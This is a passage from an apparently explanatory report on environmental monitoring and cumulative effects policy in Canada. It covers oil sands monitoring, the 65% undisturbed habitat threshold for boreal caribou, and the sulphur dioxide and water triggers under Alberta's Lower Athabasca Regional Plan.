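The independent findings did change the monitoring. A federal panel confirmed in December 2010 that the existing system was inadequate, and in February 2012 the governments of Canada and Alberta set up what is now the Oil Sands Monitoring Program. It first covered air, water and wildlife, and later added wetlands and groundwater. Oil sands companies pay up to $50 million a year for it. Governments, industry and Indigenous communities sit on its oversight committee, and the results go to all of them and to the public.

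The Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Environmental Monitoring of Oil Sands* (2014) found that five of the nine monitoring projects it checked were on schedule and four had some delays. Environment Canada would need to combine the results on air, water and wildlife to understand cumulative effects, but it had no strategy for doing so. Five First Nations and Métis communities had withdrawn, partly because the monitoring programme made little use of their knowledge. The auditors did not examine how regulators used the data.

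Alberta moved its share of the monitoring to an independent agency, then closed the agency in 2016 after a review called it a failed experiment in outsourcing. According to the Auditor General of Alberta's *Reporting on the Oil Sands Monitoring Program* (2026), by 2023 the provincial department had gone more than three years without publishing an annual report. The department has since cleared the backlog and fixed the process.

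The annual reports now describe only the work done each year. Separate "state of the environment" reports are meant to explain whether conditions are changing and whether the industry is contributing. The first of these, on surface water, came out in December 2025, almost 14 years after the programme began. As of April 2026 the department had not announced dates for the reports on air, groundwater, wetlands and biodiversity.

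The water report drew on 50 years of data from more than 150 sites, according to Water Canada's *Report finds water in Alberta oil sands region generally stable*. The Government of Alberta's summary, *State of the Environment for Water Quality and Quantity*, states that water quality in the Athabasca River did not differ consistently between sites upstream and downstream of the industry, and that there were no "obvious widespread impacts". But nickel, sulphate and some other substances were rising in the Muskeg River, a tributary, mostly at levels still below the guidelines. Some measures were also higher downstream in other tributaries near the mines. The water report suggested further investigation.

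Graney (2025) covered the same report for the Globe and Mail under a more worrying headline, *Surface water in Alberta oil sands contains high levels of dissolved metals*, and stressed the levels of arsenic, cadmium and other metals. Both accounts can be right, because a river can contain a lot of metal without the amount rising or the mines being the source. The ecologist David Schindler had argued in *Water Quality Issues in the Oil Sands Region* (2013) that the data already showed industry adding mercury and other pollutants to the Athabasca system. He could also be right even if there is no clear difference downstream, because a large river dilutes what enters it.

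The programme's budget limits how much it can measure. In March 2025 its Indigenous committee members complained that the $50 million cap had not changed since 2013, although inflation had cut its value by about a quarter. The 2025 budget exceeded the cap, at $54.5 million, because it included money unspent in earlier years, but monitoring proposals totalled about $76 million. The Fitzhugh's *Alberta won't increase oil sands monitoring funds* reports that the members would rather have no monitoring than poor monitoring that gives "a veneer of having addressed concerns". A spokesman for Alberta's environment minister replied that some of the proposals overlapped. The Government of Alberta's *Oil Sands Monitoring Program* lists a 2026–27 budget of $55.3 million, including $19.1 million for air and deposition, $11 million for core water monitoring and $0.6 million for core wetland monitoring.

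Oil sands production passed 3.3 million barrels a day in 2024, about twice the 2012 level, according to the Government of Alberta's *Report shows oilsands emissions intensity falling ahead of national ministers’ meeting* (2026). In November 2026 the province announced special royalty rates for new oil sands projects, and its *A new era of oil sands growth* (2026) sets a goal of doubling Alberta's oil production to eight million barrels a day. In April 2026, four of the five planned reports on the state of the region's environment had no publication date.

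### Water withdrawals from the Athabasca

The clearest case of regional study influencing permits concerns companies' water withdrawals from the Athabasca River. In response to the 2004 reports of the review panels for the Horizon and Jackpine mines, the fisheries department and Alberta's environment department wrote a framework to guide regulators' decisions on the combined effect of withdrawals. The first phase took effect in 2007. The second was due in January 2011 but was delayed by at least a year.

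Cronmiller reports that Alberta based its current water frameworks largely on the work of the Cumulative Environmental Management Association, a group with more than 50 members from governments, industry, First Nations and other organisations. The association used data from other programmes to make recommendations and did no monitoring of its own.

Water withdrawals are unusually well suited to management based on monitoring, because a gauge measures the river's flow continuously, companies know how much they pump, and they can pump less when the river is low. According to the Government of Alberta, withdrawals now average about 2% of the weekly flow from January to April and are typically less than 1% from May to November. These figures do not prove that the framework worked, because companies might have taken little without it.

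Alberta accepted the association's advice on managing development but not on delaying it. The association formally asked the province to set environmental limits before selling more oil sands leases, but the sales continued. Several environmental groups and First Nations left the association, and it closed in 2016 when its funding ended.

### The Northwest Territories and British Columbia

The Northwest Territories Cumulative Impact Monitoring Program has a firmer legal basis. The Mackenzie Valley Resource Management Act, a 1998 federal law, requires the government to monitor the combined impact of land and water uses, and an independent auditor to review the state of the environment at least every five years. The programme, which the territorial government took over in 2014, pays scientists and communities to study mainly caribou, fish and water.

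The results are meant to help decision-makers, including the boards that issue land-use permits and water licences. But the law's monitoring provisions do not require a board to change a permit when the results are bad. A caribou study affects a mine only if someone submits it as part of that mine's application process and the board finds it persuasive. This makes it hard to attribute a permit condition to the programme.

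British Columbia's Cumulative Effects Framework relies more on mapping than on fieldwork. The province funds the work, and its staff use records of roads, logging and other disturbance to estimate the risk to grizzly bears, moose, old forest and streams. They pass the results to the officials who decide on permits.

In May 2015 the province's auditor general reported that the government was not adequately addressing cumulative effects in its natural resource decisions. The government did not expect to fully implement its cumulative effects framework until 2021, and it kept approving projects in the meantime, much as Canada had done in the oil sands. The audit came too early to show whether the finished framework changed permits. The framework creates no new legal requirements, so officials can respond to a high-risk result only with the powers they already have.

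### Why influence is hard to trace

Like an assessment, monitoring can lead a company to change its plans before it applies for a permit, and the permit may not show this. But a rule adopted after a study may have other causes. Unchanged permits do not necessarily mean that officials ignored the data, because if monitoring correctly shows that a river is healthy, officials are right to leave the permits unchanged.

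Specialists think officials make too little use of monitoring. *Integrating environmental monitoring with cumulative effects management and decision making* (Cronmiller and Noble, 2018) concludes that monitoring programmes are often poorly connected to decisions, and that the obstacles are more institutional than scientific. *Toward cumulative effects assessment and management in the Athabasca watershed, Alberta, Canada* (Noble, Skwaruk and Patrick) reports that research participants described organisations unwilling to share data, low confidence in the water data, and a lack of leadership.

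Serious scientific obstacles remain. *Use of pre-industrial baselines to monitor anthropogenic enrichment of metals concentrations* points out that monitoring often begins only after people have become worried, so there may be no record of conditions before development. Without that record, scientists struggle to separate industrial pollution from natural variation. Old layers of lake sediment can supply a baseline for metals, but not for everything people value in a river.

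Detecting a change can also take longer than deciding whether to approve a mine. Suppose sulphate in a stream rises each year by 1% of its original level, while weather shifts the yearly average by about 10% in either direction. With *n* yearly readings, the standard error of the estimated trend is roughly 10% ÷ √(*n*³/12). After ten years this is 1.1% a year, which is larger than the trend. Scientists would need about 22 years of readings to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise, and by then sulphate would be about a fifth above its original level.

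Less frequent visits make this worse. With one reading every five years, scientists would need about eight readings over 35 years for a similar chance. The Alberta Biodiversity Monitoring Institute plans to visit each of its 1,656 sites every five years, but Cronmiller found that return visits began only in 2015, 18 years after the institute started. Averaging many sites reveals a provincial trend sooner, but it does not help an official decide about one valley.

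Regulators may also be unable to use regional results to decide on individual permits. *A critical review of the ecological status of lakes and rivers* explains that each oil sands facility operates under a separate approval. The joint programme measures the surrounding environment and does not check whether individual facilities comply with their permits. If nickel rises in a river with three mines upstream, the regulator learns that something may be wrong but not which permit to tighten, and each company can plausibly blame the others or the local geology.

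A regulator could respond without establishing who is responsible, for instance by requiring all three mines to release less nickel, but monitoring alone does not oblige it to. The Government of Canada's *Oil sands monitoring documents and reports* lists informing decisions among the joint programme's priorities for 2024–29, but this does not bind the officials who issue permits. Alberta's regional plan sets triggers that call for a response for some measurements. For most others, officials can still approve another mine after accurate monitoring has shown a growing problem and they have agreed that it needs further investigation.

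## The habitat disturbance threshold for boreal caribou

Boreal caribou are forest-dwelling herds that live from Yukon to Labrador, and federal law has listed them as threatened since 2003. Environment Canada's recovery strategy, *Woodland caribou (Rangifer tarandus caribou), boreal population* (2012), sets a limit on habitat disturbance under which at least 65% of each herd's range should be undisturbed. The government recognises 51 ranges, many of them covering thousands of square kilometres. The limit counts roads, wells, logging and recent fires together, so it covers the total disturbance that assessments of single projects tend to miss.

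### How scientists linked disturbance to calves

Boreal caribou avoid predators by spreading out across old forest that supports few other prey. After logging or fire, young growth attracts moose and deer, which support more wolves and bears. Predators also travel along roads and seismic lines, the strips that oil and gas companies clear for underground surveys.

Environment Canada's *Scientific Assessment to Inform the Identification of Critical Habitat for Woodland Caribou* (2011) compared calf recruitment, the number of calves per adult female, with the percentage of disturbed land in 24 study areas across Canada. Disturbance alone explained nearly 70% of the variation in recruitment.

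Land counted as disturbed if it had burned in the previous 40 years or lay within 500 metres of a human-made feature visible on satellite images. Land that met both criteria was counted only once. The 40-year cutoff was chosen partly because some fire records went back no further.

The scientists chose the buffer by testing how well ten different widths predicted recruitment. A buffer of 1,000 metres worked best, and 500 metres was the narrowest that did almost as well. The 500-metre buffer is therefore a cautious estimate of how far a road's effect extends, and caribou may react to some features from farther away.

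The buffer accounts for most of the disturbance in many ranges. Suppose a range of 10,000 square kilometres has no recent burns and 3,500 kilometres of widely spaced roads, each 10 metres wide. The roads occupy 0.35% of the range, but with their buffers they disturb about 35% of it. Because buffers overlap, a new road 100 metres from an existing one would add only about a tenth as much disturbance as a road on its own, which gives developers a reason to share corridors. The overlap also means that new projects add little to the measured disturbance where it is already severe. In Alberta's Little Smoky range, which is 96% disturbed, even a large new gas field could add at most four percentage points.

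### Why 65%

The scientists then estimated how likely a herd was to remain stable or grow at each level of disturbance. The probability was about 90% when 10% of the range was disturbed and 60% when 35% was disturbed. It did not drop abruptly at 35%, so the 35% figure is a policy limit rather than an ecological threshold.

Environment Canada marked 35% disturbance on the curve "for illustrative purposes only" and left managers to decide how much risk to accept. The next year's recovery strategy adopted the same figure, which leaves 65% of a herd's range undisturbed and gives the herd about a 60% chance of sustaining itself. Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Woodland caribou (Rangifer tarandus caribou)* (2017), a progress report by the renamed department, acknowledges that choosing this threshold was "a policy decision".

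A 40% risk of failure is high for a threatened animal. If all 51 ranges were exactly at the 65% limit, one would expect about 31 herds to sustain themselves and 20 not to, but the strategy's goal is for all 51 to be self-sustaining "to the extent possible". If a herd's chance of sustaining itself rises roughly linearly with the share of undisturbed habitat, requiring 80% undisturbed habitat would have raised that chance to about 78%, but it would also have closed much more land to logging and drilling. The government did publish the risk it was accepting, and it called 65% a minimum.

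### One number for every range

The 2011 assessment warned that "indiscriminate application of a single, fixed threshold" might not achieve what managers wanted, and gave two examples. Saskatchewan's Smoothstone-Wapawekka range was 33% disturbed, which was within the limit, but its herd of about 700 was declining. The disturbance was widely scattered and had left few large undisturbed areas. Manitoba's North Interlake range was 17% disturbed, but its herd had 50 to 75 animals, so few that chance events could wipe it out.

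A more general objection is that the limit treats a burn and a logging road alike. The National Boreal Caribou Knowledge Consortium's *Program report* (2026) cites a 2020 study by Johnson and colleagues, which found that fire reduces calf recruitment a quarter to a third as much as human disturbance does. Environment and Climate Change Canada's latest progress report, *Caribou (Rangifer tarandus) Boreal population* (2024), gives the same total disturbance, 83%, for Alberta's Richardson range and Quebec's Charlevoix range. Most of the disturbance in Richardson comes from fire, and its herd is stable, with more than 300 animals. In Charlevoix, nearly all of the disturbance is human, and only 16 caribou were left by 2022. The herds differ in other ways too, so this comparison can't show how much of the difference is due to fire.

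The government has made one exception to the threshold, for northern Saskatchewan's Boreal Shield range, where fire has disturbed 55% of the land and people only about 4%. After studying the herd there, the government set the minimum at 40% undisturbed habitat in 2020. It estimates that this level gives the population a 71% chance of sustaining itself. When some groups asked for a full scientific report on the range, Environment and Climate Change Canada (2020) referred them to a summary sheet with the equations and results.

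Local evidence can also justify a stricter limit. The consortium considers 65% undisturbed habitat a generally reasonable guide but warns that it may be too little where adult female survival is low. A province that wants its own number should therefore have to show how its herds differ, and accept a stricter limit if they need more habitat.

### The review of the federal and Ontario approaches

Ontario tries to make logging leave a forest similar to the one natural fires would produce, on the theory that caribou will do well there. It does not use a minimum percentage. In late 2023, 16 experts from governments, universities, forestry companies and environmental groups reviewed both approaches, and Environment and Climate Change Canada's *Scientific assessment of federal and provincial frameworks* (2024) reports their conclusions. Three of the 16 had advised on the 2011 federal assessment,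 according to a list in Schmiegelow, Crichton and colleagues (2012).

The group agreed unanimously that high levels of cumulative disturbance harm caribou, in Ontario as elsewhere. They criticized the federal model for relying on fairly coarse satellite images, giving every visible feature equal weight, and offering no clear way to judge when disturbed land has recovered. They recommended refining it with Ontario's more detailed maps.

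Their complaints about Ontario's approach were more basic. The province judges habitat by the type and age of the trees, using tables that experts drew up informally and had not updated in about 20 years, and it ignores roads. Nobody has shown that meeting its habitat targets would keep a herd alive. Logging under an approved forest plan is also exempt from the prohibitions in the province's endangered species law.

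The experts could not say whether either approach would give Ontario self-sustaining herds. Nobody had applied the federal approach there, and the experts could not work out how Ontario's many policies fit together. Almost all their population data came from 2008 to 2012. The Government of Ontario has since reported finishing surveys in four of its 14 ranges. Despite its flaws, the federal limit has the stronger basis, because scientists derived it from calf numbers.

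### What has happened to the habitat

In 2012, 21 of the 51 ranges had at least 65% undisturbed habitat. The 2017 report put the number at 19. The 2024 report applied the lower minimum to the Boreal Shield range and recalculated the earlier figures. It counted 22 ranges in 2010, 20 in 2015 and 21 in 2020, the most recent year measured.

The small improvement after 2015 came from aging burns rather than less industry. Two ranges rose to the minimum because old burns passed 40 years and no longer counted as disturbance, while Ontario's Churchill range fell below it. Human disturbance increased in 35 ranges between 2015 and 2020 and did not fall in any. That comparison is slightly biased because the mappers only added new features to the 2015 map, so they could not record any recovery. The figures also leave out the severe fires of 2021 to 2023.

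Fire makes it hard to stay within the limit, even for a government that wants to. If officials let industry disturb the full 35% of a range, the first large fire will push the range over the limit. They would have to leave room for fires in advance, and several provincial plans include no method for doing this.

Disturbance is worst in the west. All 17 ranges in Alberta and British Columbia exceed the threshold, with between 56% and 96% of each range disturbed.

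### Range plans and protection orders

Provinces and territories control most caribou habitat. The 2012 strategy called on them to write a plan for each range by October 2017, showing how they would reach or keep 65% undisturbed habitat. None fully met the deadline. According to the 2024 report, plans existed for seven whole ranges and parts of two others, and Ontario considers that its own policy covers eight more. Governments had promised plans for another 28 by 2025, though the federal department already expected delays. Quebec had made no commitment for its six ranges. Alberta had agreed to finish its plans by 2025 but now expects to do so by 2027.

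A range plan does not necessarily protect more habitat. Saskatchewan's plan for the central part of its Boreal Plain range projects that undisturbed habitat will shrink from 57% to 53% over 50 years. Alberta's plans for Cold Lake and Bistcho set a target of 65% within 50 to 100 years, but the supporting analyses project no increase for the first 50 years in Cold Lake and the first 80 in Bistcho. Some delay is unavoidable because a forest takes decades to grow back. Alberta also designs these plans to allow for economic development, recreation and Indigenous land use.

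More immediately, the province has suspended sales of underground resource rights in caribou ranges. Since 2017, companies' rights to about 1.4 million hectares have returned to the government. Environment and Climate Change Canada cautions that nobody knows how much of that land companies would have disturbed.

The Northwest Territories has done the most to link the limit to individual projects. Developers and regulators can use an online tool to calculate how a proposed project would change total disturbance. The Wek'èezhìı region's interim plan, in effect since 2022, caps human disturbance separately from the total to distinguish industry from fire. The plan resulted from the environmental assessment of a single road, so a project assessment can occasionally lead to a regional limit.

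The federal government can intervene if a province does too little. If the environment minister finds that caribou habitat lacks effective protection, the minister must recommend a protection order, but the cabinet decides whether to issue it. The 2017 report suggested that a strong agreement with a province could take the place of an order. The government has since signed agreements with seven provinces and territories. Quebec's agreement expired in 2022, and talks on a new one had stalled by the 2024 report.

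The order the federal government issued in June 2019 protects about 14,500 square kilometres of habitat on federal land. Most boreal caribou habitat is on provincial land, where the department has relied on agreements and funding. In 2023 the minister concluded that Ontario and Quebec adequately protect individual caribou, but the department considers habitat disturbance the more immediate threat in most ranges. In June 2024 the federal government began consulting on an emergency order for three ranges in Quebec, including Charlevoix.

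### Wolf control, pens and herd numbers

Some herds have grown since 2017, but the habitat limit doesn't explain the growth of all of them. Governments kill wolves every year in and around four ranges in Alberta and British Columbia where 79% to 96% of the land is disturbed. The table sorts the 26 herds with known trends in the 2024 report by whether their range met the limit and whether governments were managing the caribou or their predators.

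| Range | Growing | Stable | Declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met the limit, no intensive management | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Over the limit, no intensive management | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Over the limit, wolf control | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Over the limit, herd moved into a pen | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Among herds without intensive management, four of the seven within the limit were stable or growing, compared with eight of the 13 others. These trends provide no evidence that meeting the limit has helped, but they don't refute the 2011 curve either. They cover five years or less, while the curve estimates a herd's chances over 20 years. Also, two of the three declining herds within the limit are in Labrador, where the main problem is hunting.

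The four herds with wolf control did better, and their habitat can't explain the difference. The wolf control probably helped, though the comparison is weak because governments did not choose the ranges at random. Three herds in badly disturbed ranges also grew without wolf control. The experts who reviewed Ontario's policies wanted governments to test such measures by using them in some ranges and leaving others untreated for comparison.

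Maternity pens protect pregnant females and their newborn calves for a few weeks before releasing them. Quebec instead penned all the caribou left in two herds, seven at Val-d'Or in 2020 and 16 at Charlevoix in 2022, to stop the herds from dying out. The decline of these herds is therefore not evidence for or against maternity pens.

A herd that depends on wolf control does not count as self-sustaining under the federal definition, even if it is growing. The department regards killing wolves as a temporary measure while habitat recovers. The Cold Lake herd is stable under wolf control, but Alberta's analysis projects no increase in undisturbed habitat there for 50 years, so wolf control could continue for decades.

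## Triggers and limits in Alberta's Lower Athabasca region

The federal caribou limit leaves provinces to work out what to do once a range exceeds it. For air and water, Alberta tried to decide in advance how to respond, through its Lower Athabasca Regional Plan, which took effect in September 2012. The plan covers 93,216 square kilometres of the province's northeast, including the main oil sands mines. It combines the measures that critics of project-level assessment ask for: regional thresholds, regular measurement and a set procedure for responding.

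The Government of Alberta's *Lower Athabasca regional planning* defines limits as "clear boundaries not to be exceeded" and triggers as "warning signals". Documents called management frameworks set their numerical values for each part of the environment.

### Four levels for two gases

The air framework, the Government of Alberta's *Lower Athabasca Region* (2012), covers nitrogen dioxide, which comes from vehicles, heating and industry, and sulphur dioxide, which comes mainly from oil sands processing plants. Officials assign each monitoring station a level from 1 to 4 on two measures, the annual average and the 99th percentile of the hourly readings. The 99th percentile is the concentration that readings exceed in 1% of hours, or about 88 hours a year. The table gives the thresholds in parts per billion.

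| Threshold for entering | Nitrogen dioxide, annual average | Nitrogen dioxide, hourly 99th percentile | Sulphur dioxide, annual average | Sulphur dioxide, hourly 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 | 8 | 30 | 3 | 12 |
| Level 3 | 16 | 62 | 5 | 24 |
| Level 4 | 24 (limit) | 92 (trigger) | 8 (limit) | 36 (trigger) |

The annual limits are Alberta's existing air quality objectives, and the triggers are roughly one-third and two-thirds of those limits. Like the caribou threshold, the objectives are partly a policy choice, because they are meant to protect health and the environment as far as is feasible and "socially and politically acceptable".

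Alberta derived the hourly triggers for sulphur dioxide from its existing hourly objective of 172 parts per billion. Officials calculated the usual ratio between a station's highest reading of the year and its 99th percentile, and used that ratio to set the triggers. The Level 4 trigger of 36 implies that the highest reading is typically about 4.8 times the 99th percentile. At a station where the ratio was eight, the highest reading could exceed the objective while the 99th percentile was only 22, which is Level 2. The federal government criticised the draft partly because averaging the ratio across stations reduces the influence of the highest readings, but Alberta kept the method.

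The plan's terms of reference had proposed capping the region's industrial emissions of both gases. The framework set no caps and instead confirmed that companies would have to keep using pollution controls.

### The response and the minister's discretion

Crossing a trigger or limit starts a seven-step response. Officials verify the data, make a preliminary assessment, investigate the causes, choose actions, oversee them, evaluate the results and report to the public. They may take these steps in full or in part.

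At Level 2, the aim is to improve knowledge and to plan. At Level 3, officials must take appropriate action to keep the station out of Level 4. If the annual average exceeds the limit, they must bring emissions down. The framework lists possible tools, from public education to enforcement orders and restrictions on new sources of pollution.

The plan's response to an exceedance begins only if the environment minister finds that one has occurred. *Lower Athabasca Regional Plan 10-Year Review Part 3*, Laidlaw's 2022 post on a law blog, explains that the minister has final and binding discretion over the measurements, whether a trigger or limit has been exceeded, for how long, and whether this matters elsewhere in the region. Once the minister finds an exceedance, an official must supervise the response and report on it. If a limit has been exceeded, and not only a trigger, the minister can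 also use the plan's strongest power, which is to issue a notice that stops other officials from approving activities that affect that limit.

Ministers acknowledged trigger crossings in the reports for 2012 to 2020, even though such broad discretion could let a minister ignore bad readings. The weaknesses in the record are therefore mostly in what officials did afterwards.

### Nine years of sulphur dioxide readings

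Nitrogen dioxide stayed at Levels 1 and 2 throughout. Sulphur dioxide was more of a problem at three stations near the Syncrude and Suncor plants. The table shows these stations' sulphur dioxide levels on the hourly measure and, for the years to 2017, the combined sulphur dioxide emissions of four oil sands facilities. The figures come from Alberta Environment and Parks' *Status of Management Response for Environmental Management Frameworks, as of October 2018* (2020) and *Status of Management Response for Environmental Management Frameworks, as of December 2021* (2022).

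| Year | Lower Camp | Mannix | Mildred Lake | Emissions (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 93,537 |
| 2013 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 80,836 |
| 2014 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 45,358 |
| 2015 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 43,814 |
| 2016 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 38,417 |
| 2017 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 43,743 |
| 2018 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2019 | 3 | 2 | 2 | – |
| 2020 | 3 | 4 | 3 | – |

Laidlaw reports that Lower Camp reached Level 4 in 2016 and 2017, while the department reported in 2020 that no air limit had been exceeded since 2012. Both are correct, because Lower Camp reached Level 4 on the hourly measure, where the threshold is only a trigger. Its annual average in 2017 was 2.73 parts per billion, about a third of the limit. A news summary of the first results, SEJ's *New Oilsands Testing Uncovers Higher Levels of Air Pollution*, called Level 4 "the legal limit", which is true only of the annual average.

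The government's statement does not cover peak concentrations, because the framework sets no limit for them. The department's 2022 report describes hourly Level 4 as a condition in which peaks are "likely exceeding the hourly objective". Yet in the 2020 report, the department inferred that the plan's air quality objectives "are being met" from the fact that no limits had been exceeded. Alberta handles breaches of the hourly objective separately, through its ordinary compliance system.

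The annual limits have also been too far above measured levels to constrain anyone. No station rose above Level 2 on either annual average between 2012 and 2020. Oil sands production roughly doubled between 2012 and 2024. Companies may have controlled their pollution well, the limits may have been generous, or both.

Between 2012 and 2017 the four facilities cut their combined emissions by 53%, mostly through a project at Syncrude, but the Lower Camp station went from Level 2 to Level 4. The department did not know why. The station lies in a valley between the Syncrude and Suncor plants, so flaring and local weather may both have contributed. If Alberta had capped the region's total emissions, the facilities could have met the cap in those years while the peaks at Lower Camp got worse.

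### A decade of investigation

Laidlaw's main criticism is that the department only investigated, and never took regulatory action over Level 3 or issued directions over Level 4. The department's reports largely support this for the three stations in the table.

Officials began studying Lower Camp in 2015. After the 2017 results they proposed to examine flaring, the valley's weather, and piles of petroleum coke, a by-product that contains 6–7% sulphur. One pile had caught fire around the time of some high readings. By December 2021 the department no longer considered the work on flaring and coke a priority. It had formed a joint team with the Alberta Energy Regulator, which was modelling how each plant's emissions spread. In the preliminary results, a single stack appeared to contribute most to the Level 3 and 4 readings at all three stations. The regulator planned inspections and meetings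 with the operators for 2022, ten years after Mannix and Mildred Lake first reached Level 3.

Two plants, Syncrude's Mildred Lake and Suncor's Millennium, produced 94% of the recorded sulphur dioxide emissions in 2017. The department could have sought cuts from both while it looked for the main source.

The response was faster at Christina Lake, where Cenovus extracts oil by injecting steam underground. Readings at the station there reached Level 3 for the first time in 2020 and were close to Level 4. Several new sources of sulphur dioxide had appeared nearby, including three flare stacks and two steam generators. Cenovus applied to install more sulphur recovery equipment, due to be finished by the end of 2023. The regulator expected this to cut emissions from as much as 7 tonnes a day to about 2. The company also had to set up a programme to monitor acid deposition. Laidlaw's claim that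 the government did nothing but investigate is therefore too sweeping.

But Christina Lake was an easy case because its station checks compliance at one company's operation, so officials had an obvious place to look. At Lower Camp, where two large companies' emissions may combine, officials were still looking for the cause after six years. A regional framework is most needed in places like Lower Camp, because ordinary permit conditions can already deal with a single polluter.

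The department also lists Syncrude's emission cuts among its responses to earlier trigger crossings, but the timing makes this doubtful. Syncrude's emissions fell by 59% between 2013 and 2014. A project large enough to cut emissions that much must have been under way well before March 2014, the date of the first response report, Alberta Environment and Sustainable Resource Development's *Status of Management Response*.

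Some of the investigations led to a useful rule. Companies did not have to report nitrogen dioxide from stacks under 50 metres to the national pollution inventory, which left a gap in the figures. Since January 2019 Alberta has required facilities with provincial environmental approvals to report emissions from every stack.

The public receives this information late. Under the framework, each year's data should be available the following March, but the response report covering 2017 came out in October 2020. Alberta Environment and Protected Areas' *Lower Athabasca Region status of management response for air quality management framework* (2025) describes the situation as of December 2023, but the department did not issue it until February 2025.

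### Whether a trigger should lead to more than inquiry

The government can reasonably answer its critics that it designed triggers to start an inquiry while there is still time to avoid the limit. A Government of Alberta leaflet calls them "early warning devices", and the 2022 report argues that without adequate information, officials are unlikely to choose actions that improve the air much. The rise at Lower Camp while total emissions halved supports this, since ordering a cut in total emissions alone might have achieved nothing there.

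This is a good defence of the response to a first crossing and of most of what happened at Level 2, but a poor one of the response at Mannix, which spent six consecutive years at Level 3. The framework requires both study and action at that level. The 2022 report states more explicitly that officials must direct their efforts towards reducing emissions once a station has crossed the Level 4 trigger, or has crossed the Level 3 trigger several years in a row. They also cannot wait for a higher threshold to require action, because the hourly measure has none above Level 4.

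*Air quality data to Government of Alberta*, from the Pembina Institute, an environmental research group, counted 18 trigger exceedances in the first report and urged the government to use the plan's powers before pollution exceeded the limits.

Critics also object that the framework covers too few pollutants. In its comments on the draft plan, the federal government named fine particles, ozone, volatile organic compounds and metals as other important pollutants. Alberta acknowledged in the framework that other substances were of concern, but Laidlaw found that the province had added none by 2022.

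### Water triggers from one station's past

The surface water framework applies to the Athabasca River from about 135 kilometres upstream of Fort McMurray to its delta. Officials judge the whole stretch by monthly samples from Old Fort, near the downstream end. They track 38 indicators, including metals, nutrients and salts.

Officials based the triggers on past readings at Old Fort, using data from 1988 to 2009 for general indicators and from 1999 to 2009 for metals. They set each peak trigger so that 95% of those readings fell below it. The limits come from water quality guidelines.

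Triggers of this kind are good for detecting new change, but their baseline includes any pollution the mines had already added by the reference years. Laidlaw also notes that the triggers for ten indicators were higher than the guideline values, most of which were meant to protect aquatic life from long-term exposure. According to the framework, suspended sediment might explain the higher triggers.

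Sampling near the end of the river captures everything that enters upstream, whoever released it, but dilution can hide changes in a tributary. For example, the rise in nickel and sulphate in the Muskeg River cannot cross a trigger unless it also shows up at Old Fort.

Five water triggers were crossed in 2017, for lithium, uranium and potassium. Nine were crossed in 2020, and the substances now included arsenic, nitrogen and phosphorus. No limit was exceeded. Because concentrations vary with the river's flow, officials adjust for flow and investigate the trends that remain. The number of water quality measures under investigation grew from seven in the 2017 assessment to 13 by December 2021, when the only actions under way were improvements to monitoring. Some of the increases in concentration may be natural, but after nine years the framework had not led to any reported cut in water pollution.

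Alberta's framework for water withdrawals, updated in 2015, works more directly. It sets weekly limits that tighten as the river's flow falls, so companies know in advance what they must do, and nobody has to identify a cause before the limits apply.

### The missing frameworks

Alberta has not finished the parts of the plan that deal with land. It published a draft biodiversity framework in November 2014 and took comments until January 2015. Laidlaw heard nothing further about it, and the government's planning page still describes it as a commitment. A framework for managing the landscape as a whole is also incomplete. The groundwater framework began with interim quality triggers and no quantity triggers, because officials lacked the data.

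The region therefore has limits for two gases but none for the loss of wetlands, old forest or caribou habitat. The review panel approved the Jackpine mine expansion in 2013 despite the cumulative harm to all three. A biodiversity limit might not have stopped the expansion, but the panel would have had to explain why the project could exceed it.

The plan raised the conserved share of the region from 6% to 22%, which may be its most tangible result. The government's advisory council had proposed up to 32%. Laidlaw suggests that cost may explain the difference, since researchers had found that protecting land there meant giving up about four times as much resource value as the provincial average. The new conservation areas still allow some damaging uses, including multi-use corridors and, in one area, logging.

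Six First Nations asked for a formal review of the plan, and a panel reported to the government in 2015. The panel agreed with many of their complaints, including that the plan did not adequately protect hunting, fishing and other traditional uses of the land. It recommended a management framework for traditional land use, but its recommendations did not bind the government. The completed frameworks on the government's planning page cover air, water, groundwater and mine waste, but not traditional land use.

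### The ten-year review

The Alberta Land Stewardship Act required a review of the plan after ten years, and in its 2022 report the department expected the review to start before September of that year. The department intended to align the air framework with stricter national standards for both gases, which had taken effect in 2020. It expected this change to place the region at higher management levels even if the air stayed the same.

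The 2012 plan's triggers and limits have stayed in use past that timetable. WBEA, the association that monitors air in most of the region, still compared its 2025 readings with them.

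## Regional assessment and planning in Canada and Australia

Alberta's plan for the Lower Athabasca follows an old proposal that a government should decide how much development a region can take, then judge each project against that decision. In 2019 Canada's federal government gained a general power to assess regions. In 2025 Australia passed a law that lets the government divide a region into zones and allow some projects in them without individual approval.

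### The case for starting with the region

Noble calls the problem a "tyranny of small decisions", a phrase the economist Alfred Kahn coined in 1966 for a series of reasonable choices that lead to a result nobody chose. In the example of the fifteen developers, no official decided that the caribou should lose 46% of their habitat. With a regional assessment, a government can consider whether to accept that loss before the first developer applies.

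Duinker and Greig also argue that a government has more ways to protect a fish population than a developer, who controls only its own project. A government can reduce the harm from existing activities, from the project under review, and from future projects, which it can refuse if necessary. They think regional assessments are better suited to finding ecological thresholds, because the research has to cover more time and land than any one application does. They would draw the region's boundaries around a watershed or other natural unit instead of an administrative district.

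They endorse four proposals that Kennett made in 1999: governments should plan ahead instead of reacting to applications, take the main responsibility for cumulative effects, set objectives and thresholds, and look at regions instead of projects.

Duinker and Greig favoured scrapping cumulative effects assessment for single projects in principle, but they considered this impractical because the law required it and too few Canadian regions had plans that could replace it. They suggested instead that governments assess regions and relieve developers of small projects of most of the assessment work. Developers of large projects would still compare their projects' effects with the regional findings, and those who used the regional study would share its cost.

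Duinker and Greig left much unsettled. A project assessment starts from a proposal, but a region may have no plan to assess, in which case assessors have to imagine several possible futures for it. Duinker and Greig also had no specific ideas about how governments should carry out their new responsibility, and they could cite few successes. Specialists had worked on a framework for the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive area of southern Ontario, but nobody put it into effect.

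The argument about power is convincing, since only a body with authority over all the projects can keep their combined effects within a limit. But a government with that authority might not use it.

### What Canada's 2019 Act allows

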